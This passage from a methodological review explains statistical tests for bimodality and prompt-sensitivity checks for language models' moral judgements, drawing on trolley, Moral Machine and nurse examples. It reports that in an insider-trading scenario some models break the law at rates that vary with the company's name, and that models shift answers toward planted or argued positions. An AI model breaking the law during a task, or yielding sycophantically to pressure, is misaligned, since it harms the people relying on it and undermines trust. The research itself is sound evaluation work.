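Suppose a model rates how acceptable it would be for the nurse to keep quiet, on a seven-point scale. In 100 runs it answers 2 in 48 cases, 4 in 4 cases and 6 in 48 cases. The skewness is 0. The average squared distance from the mean is 3.84 and the average fourth power of the distance is 15.36, so the kurtosis is $15.36 / 3.84^2 = 1.04$ and the coefficient is 0.96. If the model instead answers 3, 4 and 5 in 10, 80 and 10 cases, the kurtosis is 5 and the coefficient is 0.20. (The full formula includes a correction for sample size, which changes these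 values to 0.91 and 0.19.)

The coefficient can be misleadingly high for a lopsided distribution with only one peak. Suppose the 100 answers are 60 at point 7, 25 at point 6, 10 at point 5 and 5 at point 4. The only peak is at point 7, and the counts fall steadily below it, but the coefficient is 0.72. Pfister and colleagues constructed a similar case, in which a skewed distribution with one peak scored higher than a distribution that clearly had two. This matters for moral ratings because a model with a firm view will often give answers bunched at one end of the scale. The coefficient also has no known sampling distribution, so it can't be used for a proper significance test.

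For forced choices it is useless. Code "report" as 1 and "keep quiet" as 0, and let $p$ be the rate of reporting and $q = 1 - p$. Then

$$\text{skewness}^2 = \frac{1}{pq} - 4, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{pq} - 3$$

The kurtosis equals the squared skewness plus 1, so the coefficient is exactly 1 whatever the value of $p$. A model that reports in 99 runs out of 100 gets the same score as N.

With two options, the place to look for peaks is in how the probability varies over prompts. A researcher could write 20 wordings of the nurse's case and record the probability of "report" under each. These 20 numbers can take any value from 0 to 1, so their distribution can have any shape. A model like M would produce one cluster near 0.05 and another near 0.95, and a model like N a single cluster near 0.5. (Two clusters do not by themselves show two opposed preferences, since a single-peaked internal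 score can also produce them.)

If the probabilities are estimated by counting answers, each wording needs enough runs. With one run per wording, every estimated rate is 0 or 1, so N would appear to have two perfect clusters. With ten runs per wording, nearly all of N's estimated rates would fall between 20% and 80%, in one broad hump.

### The dip test

The dip test, which the statisticians J. A. and P. M. Hartigan published in 1985, works from the cumulative curve: the share of answers at or below each value. If a distribution has one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. With two peaks, it steepens, flattens and steepens again. The dip is the smallest achievable gap between the data's curve $F_n$ and a single-peaked curve $G$, where the gap between two curves is their largest vertical distance:

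$$\text{Dip}(F_n) = \inf_{G}\,\sup_x |F_n(x) - G(x)|$$

The largest possible dip is 0.25. Mächler points out in *Dip Test Distributions, P-values, and other Explorations* that data with half of the values at one point and half at another reach this maximum.

The test compares the dip with those of random samples of the same size from a flat distribution, to check whether it is larger than chance would produce. A flat distribution is the borderline case because it has no second peak but is easily mistaken for a distribution with two. In Mächler's example, quality ratings of 63 statistics departments have a dip of 0.060. A dip at least that large occurs in 8.7% of flat samples of the same size, so the ratings are not convincing evidence of two peaks.

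The dip test is more conservative than the bimodality coefficient. Freeman and Dale (2012) compared the two on simulated data in *Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process*. They mixed two groups of responses and varied the distance between them, the share of each, the skew and the sample size (250 to 2,000). The dip test never indicated two peaks when there was only one group, while the coefficient did in 14% or 21% of cases (the paper gives both figures). However, the dip test detected two groups only about 60% of the time when both were present.

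Some of those misses were correct results, because the distribution had only one peak. Freeman and Dale counted every mixture of two groups as bimodal, even when the centres were only one standard deviation apart. Two equally large bell curves of the same width merge into a single peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. In the larger samples without skew, the dip test needed a distance of about three standard deviations when the groups were equal in size, and about five when the smaller group made up 10% of the responses. The test could therefore easily miss a minority answer close to the main one.

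Very large samples create the opposite problem, since the test can then pick up a second peak too small to matter. Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025), in *Z-Dip*, illustrate this with two distributions that look alike, each with a negligible second bump. The test classified the one with 1,000 values as single-peaked and the one with 100,000 as having several peaks. They propose a standardized score,

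$$Z = \frac{\text{Dip}(F_n) - \mu_n}{\sigma_n}$$

where $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$ are the mean and standard deviation of the dip in flat samples of size $n$. A score above 1.85 indicates more than one peak at any sample size from 20 upwards. For very large samples, they average the score over random subsets of 100 values, which made both of their look-alike distributions come out as single-peaked.

Di Martino and colleagues call these detections false positives, but in their simulations, samples from a true bell curve almost never triggered the test, and did so even less often as the samples grew. The bump in the large sample was real but tiny, so a researcher with thousands of replies should report how many answers the second peak contains as well as whether it is significant.

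### Ties on short scales

The dip test's comparison samples come from a continuous range, where no two values are the same. On a seven-point scale, nearly all answers share a value with others, so the test can detect the gaps between the points of the scale. In an example from the standard software's documentation, *Hartigan's Dip Test Statistic for Unimodality* (Maechler and Ringach, 2025), the four values 0, 0, 1 and 1 give a p-value of 0. Four runs of N that happened to split evenly would therefore count as overwhelming evidence of two peaks.

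A single-peaked cumulative curve can jump only at its peak, whereas the curve of tied data jumps at every value that has answers. Wherever only the data's curve jumps, the gap between the two curves reaches at least half the height of the jump. Because the single-peaked curve can match only one jump, the dip is always at least half the share of the second most common answer.

Suppose 100 ratings are distributed as 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 over points 2 to 6. These ratings have a single peak, at 4, but their dip is 0.10 and the 5% threshold for 100 values is only about 0.05, so the test would strongly reject a single peak.

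One remedy is to break the ties by adding a little random noise to every answer, then smooth the result and count the peaks. *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment* used this method on people's repeated ratings of their own states. It added less noise than an earlier study had, to make the method more sensitive to extra peaks, and found two peaks in 4.9% of the distributions from the short scale. Because the amount of noise affects the result, an analyst should try several amounts.

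A more direct check is to compare the count in the middle with the count at a peak. In the earlier example with 48 ratings of 2 and 48 of 6, the three points in between received 4 answers altogether. If the middle region were as common as one of the peaks, a split as uneven as 4 to 48 would occur less than once in a billion samples. If the counts at three neighbouring points are instead 20, 14 and 20, a split of 14 to 20 or more uneven in that direction would occur by chance about one time in five, so the dip is very weak evidence of two peaks. The check finds two peaks too easily if the analyst chooses the peaks and the valley after seeing the data, so it is best to confirm them on a second set of runs.

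### One group or two

Mixture models approach the question from the other side, by asking whether two groups describe the data better than one. The analyst fits a single bell curve to the answers, then a combination of two. The combination always fits at least as well, because it has five adjustable numbers (two means, two widths and the share of one curve) and the single curve has only two. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) corrects for this:

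$$BIC = k\ln n - 2\ln L$$

Here $k$ is the number of adjustable numbers, $n$ the number of answers and $L$ the likelihood, which measures how well the fitted model accounts for the data. The model with the lower BIC is preferred. With 100 answers, three extra adjustable numbers add $3 \times \ln 100 \approx 13.8$ to the BIC, so the two-curve model must raise $\ln L$ by more than 6.9 to be preferred.

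Freeman and Dale used a related criterion, AIC, which adds a penalty of only 2 for each adjustable number, whatever the sample size. Two curves scored better than one on AIC in 81% of the simulations that contained a single group. BIC's larger penalty should prevent some of these false alarms, but probably not those caused by skew, because two bell curves fit a skewed distribution better than one does. As the sample grows, that advantage increases in proportion to $n$, while BIC's penalty increases only with $\log n$.

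Ties are an even greater problem here than for the dip test. One of the two curves can narrow onto a single point of the scale, and as its width approaches zero, the likelihood grows without limit. The comparison would then favour two groups whenever an answer repeats. Analysts can avoid this by setting a minimum width or by using a model that assigns probability only to the scale's seven points.

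For forced choices, the same idea applies to the counts under each wording. One model assumes that every wording has the same rate of reporting, and another assumes that each wording has one of two rates. A fair comparison also needs a third model, in which the rates vary around one central value. Without it, almost any real sensitivity to wording would look like two groups, because two rates fit varying counts better than a single shared rate does.

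No test suits every kind of answer. For probabilities over many prompts, the dip test is a reasonable first choice because few of them are exactly equal. For ratings, the raw counts are more reliable than any of the standard tests.

### Shapes in the Moral Machine

Kwon and colleagues give the broadest published view of such probabilities in moral dilemmas. They used the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must hit one of two groups. The dilemmas vary along nine dimensions: the number of people, their age, fitness, gender and social status, whether they are humans or pets, whether they are pedestrians or passengers, whether they obey the law, and whether the car has to swerve. An earlier online experiment had collected many people's choices.

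The researchers generated 1,000 random scenarios for each dimension and gave them to 32 open models. They began each model's reply with "Case" and read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token, so the models could not reason first. They measured confidence as $(p_1 - p_2)^2$, which is 0 for an even split and 0.81 for a split of 95 to 5.

Plots for three of the models (Llama3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B) on two dimensions show shapes ranging from bimodal to skewed. Kwon and colleagues describe these shapes but do not test for two peaks. Two peaks can also result from using case numbers as answers. If the younger group is equally often in Case 1 and Case 2, a model that always spares the young will give "1" a probability near 0 in half of the scenarios and near 1 in the other half. Its mutual information will be close to 1 bit, although its preference never changes.

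Confidence varied more between models than between dimensions. Most Gemma models were strongly confident across dimensions and most Llama models weakly confident, while a few models, such as Qwen3-0.6B, varied considerably from one dimension to another. People strongly prefer to save the larger group but are close to indifferent between swerving and staying on course, whereas most models were about equally confident on both questions.

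This suggests that a model's typical confidence depends more on how its developers built and trained it than on the dilemma. A sharp peak in a Gemma model's answers is therefore weak evidence that the dilemma was easy. But the finding may not extend to other ways of asking. In the study of social robots described earlier, the share of unanimous results varied about as much between kinds of trade-off as between models.

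### What dropout changed

Kwon and colleagues then used dropout to make the models less predictable and measured whether the models' choices came closer to people's. Dropout sets a random share of a model's attention weights to zero. These weights determine how much each earlier token influences the processing of the current one. Developers normally use dropout only during training, but the researchers applied it while the models answered, at rates of 5% and 10%.

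The study measured the model's agreement with people on a separate set of 10,000 scenarios that mixed the nine dimensions. For each dimension, it calculated how much a feature changes, on average, a character's chance of being spared. For example, a value of 0.5 for age means that being young rather than elderly raises the chance by 50 percentage points. The nine values form a profile, and the study reports the straight-line distance between the model's profile and the human one.

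At a dropout rate of 10%, the distance fell for 24 of the 32 models, rose for seven and stayed the same for one. It fell from 0.70 to 0.55 for Llama-3.1-70B and from 1.81 to 1.30 for Qwen3-1.7B, which improved the most. Total entropy and mutual information rose, while conditional entropy hardly changed. Models with larger gains in mutual information tended to move closer to the human profile.

A smaller distance could mean that a model weighs the competing values more as people do, or only that its preferences have become weaker. Many models favour the same side as people, but more strongly. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), GPT-4 models scored above 0.9 for saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, compared with about 0.6 for people. Adding noise to such a model's choices would bring both scores closer to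 the human ones, even if the model still gave the two considerations equal weight.

A model that disagrees with people can also move closer to the human profile if its preferences weaken. A model that chose at random would have a profile of nine zeros. Its distance from the human profile would be about 1.1, based on the rounded human values that bin Ahmad and Takemoto give. In Kwon and colleagues' study, 22 of the 32 models started further away than that, so they could have moved closer by losing their preferences altogether. Qwen3-1.7B's final distance of 1.30 is still larger than that of a model choosing at random.

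A check with human annotators has the same weakness. Three people judged 100 of Qwen3-1.7B's questions, and dropout reduced the mean squared difference between their average choices and the model's from 0.369 to 0.263. Answering "50%" to every question would have given an error of at most 0.25.

The entropy results nevertheless count against a simple loss of preference. Kwon and colleagues attribute the closer agreement mainly to reduced overconfidence. But if dropout had made the models less sure about individual scenarios, conditional entropy should have risen, and on average it did not. If the order of the groups is balanced, a model that responds only to who is in danger will choose each case number half the time, for a total entropy of 1 bit. A lower total means that the model leans towards one number regardless of who is in that group. The rise in total entropy therefore suggests that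 dropout may have weakened this tendency, which would give the characters more influence on the choice.

More randomness is unlikely to remove most of the difference between models and people. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of 106 models to questions about values with those of about 95,000 survey respondents. The difference in means accounted for about 92% of the squared distance between the two distributions, and the difference in spread accounted for the rest. Their method summarizes each distribution by its mean and spread, so it cannot show whether any model's answers had two peaks.

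A fairer test of the dropout result would compare it with the effect of shrinking all preferences by the same proportion. A researcher could multiply all nine values in a model's original profile by a single factor between 0 and 1, chosen to bring the profile as close as possible to the human one. This weakens every preference but leaves their relative importance unchanged. If dropout brought the model closer still, it must have shifted the relative importance of the values towards the human pattern. There is some reason to doubt that it did, since dropout moved models further from people on certain dimensions, including age and species.

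## Checking whether wording or context produced the peaks

Suppose a researcher tests the nurse's case under 20 wordings and finds two clusters of "report" rates, one near 5% and one near 95%. The clusters could reflect two opposed moral preferences, but they could also arise because the wordings in one cluster all list "report" first or all ask for advice. The researcher has to rule out such causes before treating the clusters as evidence of moral preferences.

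### A crossed design

Suppose wording A asks "What should I do?" and lists "report" first, while wording B asks "Which is morally better?" and lists it second. Model M reports the error in 95% of runs under A and 5% under B, but this doesn't show whether the question or the order made the difference. A crossed design tests every combination, which here means adding two more prompts. These are three of the possible results:

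| Prompt | If only order matters | If only the question matters | If it takes both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What should I do?", "report" first (A) | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| "What should I do?", "report" second | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| "Which is morally better?", "report" first | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| "Which is morally better?", "report" second (B) | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A fuller design could also vary the labels (A and B, or 1 and 2), the language, and whether the nurse or the colleague is asking. Two versions of each of the five factors make 32 prompts, and running each prompt 100 times produces 3,200 replies.

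Mutual information measures how much the answer depends on the prompt as a whole. To divide that dependence among the factors, it is easier to work with variance. Code "report" as 1 and "keep quiet" as 0, and let $p_k$ be the rate of reporting under prompt $k$ and $\bar{p}$ the average rate over all $K$ prompts. Then

$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k(1-p_k) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (p_k-\bar{p})^2$$

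The left side is the total variance of the answers. The first term on the right is the variation between runs of the same prompt, and the second is the variation between prompts. For M under wordings A and B, the total of 0.25 splits into 0.0475 and 0.2025, so 81% of the variance comes from the wording, while for N the share is zero.

When every factor has two versions, each factor contributes $D^2/4$ to the second term, where $D$ is the difference between the average rates under its two versions. If only order matters, $D$ is 0.90 for order and 0 for the question, so order accounts for the full 0.2025. If the rate shifts only when both order and question change, $D$ is 0.45 for each factor, and each accounts for a third of the variation between prompts. The remaining third comes from their interaction, meaning the effect of the specific combination.

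The split is reliable only if each prompt has enough runs. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied a similar formula to scores on standard benchmarks, but ran each prompt only once. Their wording component therefore includes random variation between runs, and they treat it as an upper bound. With 100 runs per prompt, chance adds at most 0.0025 to the second term.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) gives an example of such a split. Two language models rewrote complaints in the voices of different personas, and a system called Jev estimated the probability of a monetary remedy. Systematic differences between the two rewriting models accounted for 47% of the variance in estimates for the same complaint. Another 39% came from a component that was mostly paraphrase, 12% from option order and run-to-run noise, and only 1.6% from consistent effects of persona. A researcher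 who asks a language model to reword the nurse's case should therefore use more than one model, since each may shift all its rewordings in the same direction.

### Changes that should and should not matter

Option order, labels and punctuation carry no moral information, so any effect they have on the answers is a fault. A model should, however, take the harm to the patient into account, because it is morally relevant.

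Many changes fall between these extremes. "Should I report it?" is a request for advice, while "Is it permissible to report it?" is a question about whether the act is allowed. An act can be permissible without being advisable. The nurse and the colleague may have different duties. A question in another language may suggest a country with different rules. It is best to decide before collecting answers which of these changes should not affect the answer, because people can rationalise almost any result afterwards.

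Studies often average over irrelevant factors, as MoralChoice does with its six question forms. This keeps a preference for the first option from being mistaken for a preference for reporting. But studies should also report the separate rates, because the average cannot distinguish M from N.

### GPT-4o and the trolley problem

One replication shows how much the form of a question can matter. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Johannes Himmelreich repeated a 2025 experiment by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl that used two classic dilemmas. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. In the footbridge dilemma, someone has to push a person in front of the trolley to stop it. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, approved of the sacrifice more often in the original experiment than GPT-4o, which does not.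 Pfeffer and colleagues took this as evidence that reasoning makes models more utilitarian, meaning more inclined to choose whatever has the best overall consequences.

Their prompt named the dilemma without describing it: "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" It then required a "Yes" or "No" and the number of people who would die. Himmelreich compared this prompt with three variants. One reversed the order to "No or Yes", one replaced the name of the dilemma with a full description, and one changed the question to whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. Himmelreich ran each prompt 100 times on each of four OpenAI models. The table gives the percentage of "Yes" answers.

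| Dilemma and model | Original | Reversed order | Full description | "Morally permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| Trolley, GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge, o3-mini (reasoning) | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
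| Footbridge, o3 (reasoning) | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

On the trolley problem, GPT-4o said "Yes" 14% of the time to "Should I...?" and 99% of the time to "Is it morally permissible...?". Most of this difference came from non-answers rather than from opposition turning into support. When asked "Should I...?", GPT-4o refused 21% of the time, discussed the dilemma without giving a clear answer 48% of the time, and said "No" only 17% of the time. The non-answers, 69% in all, account for about four fifths of the difference.

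Himmelreich attributes the non-answers to safety behaviour triggered by the request for advice. That can only be part of the explanation, because the prompt with the full description also included a request for advice, "Should I pull the lever?", and every answer was "Yes". GPT-4o gave large numbers of non-answers only when the prompt contained both the dilemma's name and a request for advice, so the two factors interacted.

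The trolley results undermine the original conclusion, since GPT-4o-mini does not reason before answering and still said "Yes" in all 100 replies to the original prompt. But its answers may not be a considered judgement either, because it also said "Yes" when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "Yes" and "No" in the prompt.

The footbridge results are more mixed. GPT-4o opposed pushing the person in 97% to 100% of replies under all four prompts, which is good evidence of a firm answer. The reasoning models often refused to answer the original prompt, o3-mini in 86% of replies and o3 in 55%. With a full description, o3-mini stopped refusing and said "Yes" in 71% of replies, while o3 still refused in 30% and said "Yes" in 43%. Reversing "Yes or No" did little to change how often either model said "Yes", but it turned many refusals into "No". For o3, refusals fell from 55% to 28% and "No" rose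 from 40% to 66%.

In 92% of replies, GPT-4o-mini answered that pushing was permissible, but it almost never recommended pushing. Himmelreich describes the variants as semantically equivalent, which is too strong for this pair because someone could consistently think pushing is allowed and still not recommend it. Pooling these answers would produce two sharp peaks, one from each question.

*A moral Turing test* notes that people are less willing to sacrifice one person by pushing than by pulling a lever. Philosophers disagree about whether the difference between pushing and pulling should matter, so the gap between GPT-4o's trolley and footbridge answers is not a framing error in the way that an order effect is.

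### Counting non-answers

Researchers should count non-answers as a separate outcome. For GPT-4o's replies to the original trolley prompt, counting non-answers as "not yes" gives an approval rate of 14% and makes the model look opposed to pulling the lever. Dropping them leaves 31 replies, of which 14 (45%) are "Yes", and makes the model look evenly divided. Neither description fits, because the model approved of the same act in 99% to 100% of replies to two other prompts.

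When a model refused to answer, the researchers in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* sent a standard follow-up asking it to choose an option. Mixing these choices with first replies is misleading because they show what the model does after a second request. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures how much a model's ratings vary over ten runs. If fewer than two ratings are valid, it marks the variation as undefined instead of zero, so that a model that always refuses does not look perfectly stable.

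A study with enough replies should also count refusals separately from replies that engage with the question but leave the choice open. A reply that gives the nurse's reasons on both sides may express real indecision, whereas a one-line refusal may come from a safety rule or a filter outside the model.

The format of the question can create or remove this outcome. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave their four models Reddit conflicts without telling them to judge, 21% of replies contained no verdict. With a fixed set of verdicts to choose from, that share was 2% or less, and the share of replies that blamed the narrator fell from 38% to 9%. Some of that drop may come from coding the free text, since two people who sorted 100 such replies into the five verdicts agreed on only 66% of them. They agreed on 89% when deciding only whether the narrator was at fault, so coding errors probably don't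 explain the whole drop.

### Drift over time

Even an identical prompt may produce a different distribution a few days later. On 5 March 2026, Himmelreich sent GPT-4o the original trolley prompt 1,000 times, and 30% of the answers were "Yes". Nine days later, with the same model version and settings, 14 of 100 answers were "Yes". If the true rate had stayed the same, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. In the original experiment, Pfeffer and colleagues had found 41.5% with the same version.

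The cause is unknown. Himmelreich suggests that OpenAI may have changed a safety filter outside the model, but other changes to its servers are possible. OpenAI's replies include a code, the system fingerprint, that identifies the server configuration. Himmelreich did not record it and recommends that future studies do so.

Drift in a model's answers over time can look like an effect of wording. If a researcher had tested wording A on 5 March and wording B on 14 March, a gap of 16 points could have appeared even if the wordings had identical effects. Running all the prompts in random order within each session prevents this. A study that spans several days should also repeat one unchanged prompt in every session to measure how much the answers drift.

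### Order, labels and the word "yes"

In Moral Machine scenarios, where a self-driving car must hit one of two groups, a model's preference for a label can look like a moral preference. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, replicated an earlier experiment by Takemoto with Llama 2 7B and 50,000 scenarios. The software that generated the scenarios had not balanced the two options. For example, choosing Case 1 favoured pets over humans about three times as often as it favoured humans over pets, so a model that always chose Case 1 would seem to prefer pets.

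When Oh and Demberg replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all of Llama 2's valid answers were "(B)", and most of its apparent preferences reversed. They then balanced the scenarios and tested more models. One version of OLMo chose Case 2 in 99% of them. Llama 3.1 70B used the two labels almost equally and had more consistent preferences, especially for saving more lives and for saving humans over pets. Yet it chose the same group under all 16 prompt formats in only 12.6% of scenarios. (The temperature was 0.6, so some of the changes are ordinary run-to-run variation.)

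Two of Oh and Demberg's prompt changes help distinguish a preference for a label from a preference for a position. One swaps only the labels, and the other swaps only the descriptions. A model that always chose "Case 1" would switch groups after either change, while a model that always chose the first position would switch only after the second. Mistral 7B switched groups in 10% of scenarios after the label swap and in 78% after the description swap. Oh and Demberg attribute this to a preference for a label, but a preference for a position fits the numbers better.

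A yes/no question has a further complication, because "yes" is both a word and a verdict. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten recent models on 20 dilemmas with about 1.35 million calls. Some prompts asked whether the model approved of an action and others whether it opposed it, with "yes" printed first or second. Let $p_+$ be the rate at which the model favours the action when "yes" means favouring it, and $p_-$ the rate when "no" does. Then

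$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

Here $z$ measures the model's position on the dilemma, and $b$ measures its bias toward the word "yes". Both range from −1 to 1. A model that always says "yes" has a $z$ of 0 and a $b$ of 1.

With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average $b$ of −0.91 when "yes" came first, so it usually said "no" to both questions. Huang compared the two printed orders and split this figure into −0.70 for the word "no" and −0.21 for the last position. This model had fewer usable complete sets of answers than planned. With reasoning on, the overall bias shrank by 0.70.

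This comparison missed a different bias in GPT-5.6-Luna, whose $b$ was only −0.08. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced their order, the model favoured whichever option affirmed the question, by 0.42 on the same scale. A study that balanced only the word and its position would not have detected this bias.

Order effects can also reverse with the question form. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), order had little effect on most models' answers to moral questions. The main exception was GPT-5-mini, which leaned towards the first option by 16 percentage points when restating its view openly, but towards the last option by 23 points in yes/no questions. Averaging over the question forms would hide much of this effect.

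Huang's results also suggest how a trivial change can produce two sharp clusters. Huang obtained a separate estimate of each model's position, $\theta$, from graded ratings, and fitted the formula

$$p_\pm = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(\theta \pm m)/s\right)}$$

Here $m$ is the push from the question form and $s$ measures how gradually the choice changes as $\theta$ moves from one side to the other. If a model is undecided ($\theta = 0$), $m$ has to be about three times $s$ to produce M's rates of 95% and 5%. The fitted values of $s$ ranged from 0.03 to 0.95. A push of 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1 is enough at $s = 0.03$, but at $s = 0.95$ the push would have to be larger than the length of the whole scale.

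With the same small push and $s = 0.03$, a model with $\theta = 0.3$ would choose the same action more than 99% of the time under both forms. Consistent with this, the two forms gave the most different answers in dilemmas where a model was close to undecided, and nearly the same answers where it had a clear position. Two clusters may therefore come from a model that is almost indifferent, receives a different small push from each form, and needs only a small push to choose one action nearly every time.

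Stable answers also do not prove that a model is unaffected by wording, because all the test questions may have been easy for it. Oh and Demberg found that models were highly accurate across prompt formats when one option spared everybody. This shows that the models could follow the instructions, but it is little evidence of how they would handle a close case.

One way to avoid the problem is to remove the options. When Huang let models state a decision in their own words and had other models classify it, 97.5% of replies contained a clear choice. The two classifying models agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored. For a typical model, the free-text results correlated at 0.87 with its graded ratings, so researchers can recover a model's position from free text without a response code. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment probably had a much higher rate of non-answers because its prompt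 did not ask for a decision.

### Names, instructions and languages

Details of the story can matter as much as the format. In the insider-trading scenario described earlier, changing only the simulated company's name changed how often Llama 3.3 70B broke the law. With 300 runs for each name, the rate was 43% for "Meridian Partners", 53% for "Granite Capital", 77% for "WhiteStone Inc" and 88% for "Phoenix Asset Management". These gaps are much larger than the variation between repeated batches of the same prompt. The four rates are also spread out, so strong sensitivity to wording need not produce two clusters.

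Across 36 versions of the scenario with different names, formatting and sentence structure, three models' violation rates ranged from 0% to a maximum of between 70% and 88%. The Claude and GPT models refused to break the law in every version. They may have favored obeying the law too strongly for wording to matter, since insider trading is illegal and the scenario makes this plain.

The placement of instructions also affects verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the instructions for judging the Reddit conflicts from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, and 22.5% of verdicts changed. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of them. When nothing was changed, the models gave inconsistent verdicts in only 8.3% of cases on average. The effect of asking for the explanation first is harder to classify as a fault, because it gives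 the model more text to base its verdict on.

The effect of language has been harder to isolate. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They scored how well the models' moral judgements matched those of human annotators using weighted F1, where 1 is a perfect match. On a dataset with separate annotators for each language, the scores were 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

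Poor translation does not seem to be the main cause, because this dataset was available in all six languages and the gap remained. Even on dilemmas with Chinese annotations, the models scored highest in Russian, at 0.51, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind. Farid and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of one model, Qwen-3.5-27B, which relied mostly on consequences in five languages and mostly on duties in Hindi.

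These scores measure agreement with annotators, so they do not show how a model's answers are distributed. A low score in Hindi could reflect a different moral judgement, weaker command of the language, or more disagreement among the Hindi annotators. To find out whether language produces separate peaks, a researcher would have to run the same dilemma many times in each language and include clear cases to check comprehension. If a model gets the clear cases right in Hindi but still resolves the nurse's case differently than in English, poor comprehension is a much less likely explanation.

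### Morally relevant context

Wording tests hold the situation fixed. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) changed the situation in ways known to influence people. They started with 302 ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages, and wrote up to three variations of each. One spelled out the benefits of breaking the moral rule, another added vivid emotional detail, such as terrified screams, and a third replaced strangers with people close to the agent, such as family.

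They tested 22 models with MoralChoice's six question forms and 60 runs per scenario. In the original scenarios, 19 mostly followed the rule. Nearly all models became more likely to break it under the variations, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Stating the benefits had the largest average effect. Models that strongly followed the rule in the original scenarios shifted about as much as the others.

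An average shift of 10 points could come from a small shift in every scenario or a complete reversal in one out of ten. Only a complete reversal could produce two widely separated clusters for the same dilemma, so checking whether wording or context produced the peaks requires the rate for each scenario.

The three variations also differ in how much they should affect a model's answers. Closeness to the victims arguably changes the agent's obligations, though not under an impartial moral theory. The emotional version mostly describes suffering that the original already implied, so a strict reader could treat its effect as a framing error. Sauter and Schirmer call all three dimensions morally relevant, but a model that ignored the screams in the emotional version would not obviously be wrong.

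A survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios found shifts in the same direction, but with a different order of importance. People shifted most when the victims were close to the agent (12 points) and least when the benefits were explicit (8 points). Models that agreed with people on the original scenarios did not necessarily respond to context as people did. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, matched the human classification in 45% of the original scenarios, but its shifts under emotional detail correlated slightly negatively with people's. People's answers to one version of a dilemma are therefore a poor guide to how a model's answers should change in another.

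### Opposing views

Someone else's opinion is another kind of context. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Baihui Wang and Bernard Koch measured how it affects eight models' answers to 78 moral dilemmas. They recorded the distribution of each model's answers on a seven-point scale, from strong preference for one option to strong preference for the other. They then repeated the measurement after adding a reminder of the model's most common answer and an argument for a different one.

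Models moved towards nearby views and much less towards distant ones. When the argument favoured an answer at most two points away, the average rating moved 30% to 50% of the way towards it. When the answer was four or more points away, the rating moved only 7% to 24% of the way. The drop was statistically significant in five of the eight models.

The distance at which movement dropped also differed between models. The estimated threshold was 2.3 points for Phi-4, 3.6 for GPT-4o, 4.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 for Qwen-3.7-Max. Sonnet never adopted the proposed answer in 157 trials at distances of four to six points. DeepSeek-V3.2 instead placed more probability on the proposed answer when that answer was further away, up to about four points.

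When the argument supported an answer far from a model's original one, every model gave less probability to its original answer but placed almost none on the exact answer supported. The probability mostly moved to other points on the scale. A distant opposing view therefore tends to weaken or widen the original peak without creating a second one at the opposing position.

Wang and Koch checked several alternative explanations. The effect remained after they accounted for argument quality, as rated by another model, and when they regenerated the arguments. Three of the four models did not show it on a set of 17 factual questions, but that is too few questions to conclude that the pattern is specific to morality.

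The reminder of the model's own answer complicates the results, because a second experiment showed that such reminders can strongly influence a model's choice. The researchers planted an answer that the model had not favoured and attributed it to the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o then preferred the planted answer in 91% of trials when it was attributed to the model, 44% when it was attributed to the user and 17% when it was attributed to another AI. The effect was much weaker in the five newer models, which preferred planted answers attributed to themselves over their original answers in 12% to 42% of trials. The first experiment used trials with the reminder and no argument as a control, but its thresholds may still not apply to ordinary conversations, where nobody tells the model what it said before.

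Group opinion had a less gradual effect. In a third experiment, three other copies of the model argued for assigned positions. Two less capable models lost confidence steadily as more copies disagreed. The five more capable models kept or increased their confidence when two of the three copies disagreed, and three of these models lost confidence only when all three copies disagreed. A prompt that reports what "everyone on the ward" thinks could therefore have a different effect from one that reports what most people think. In the nurse's case, the opinions of others belong in the design as a separate factor, since a stray sentence about them could separate two clusters.

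### People also show these effects

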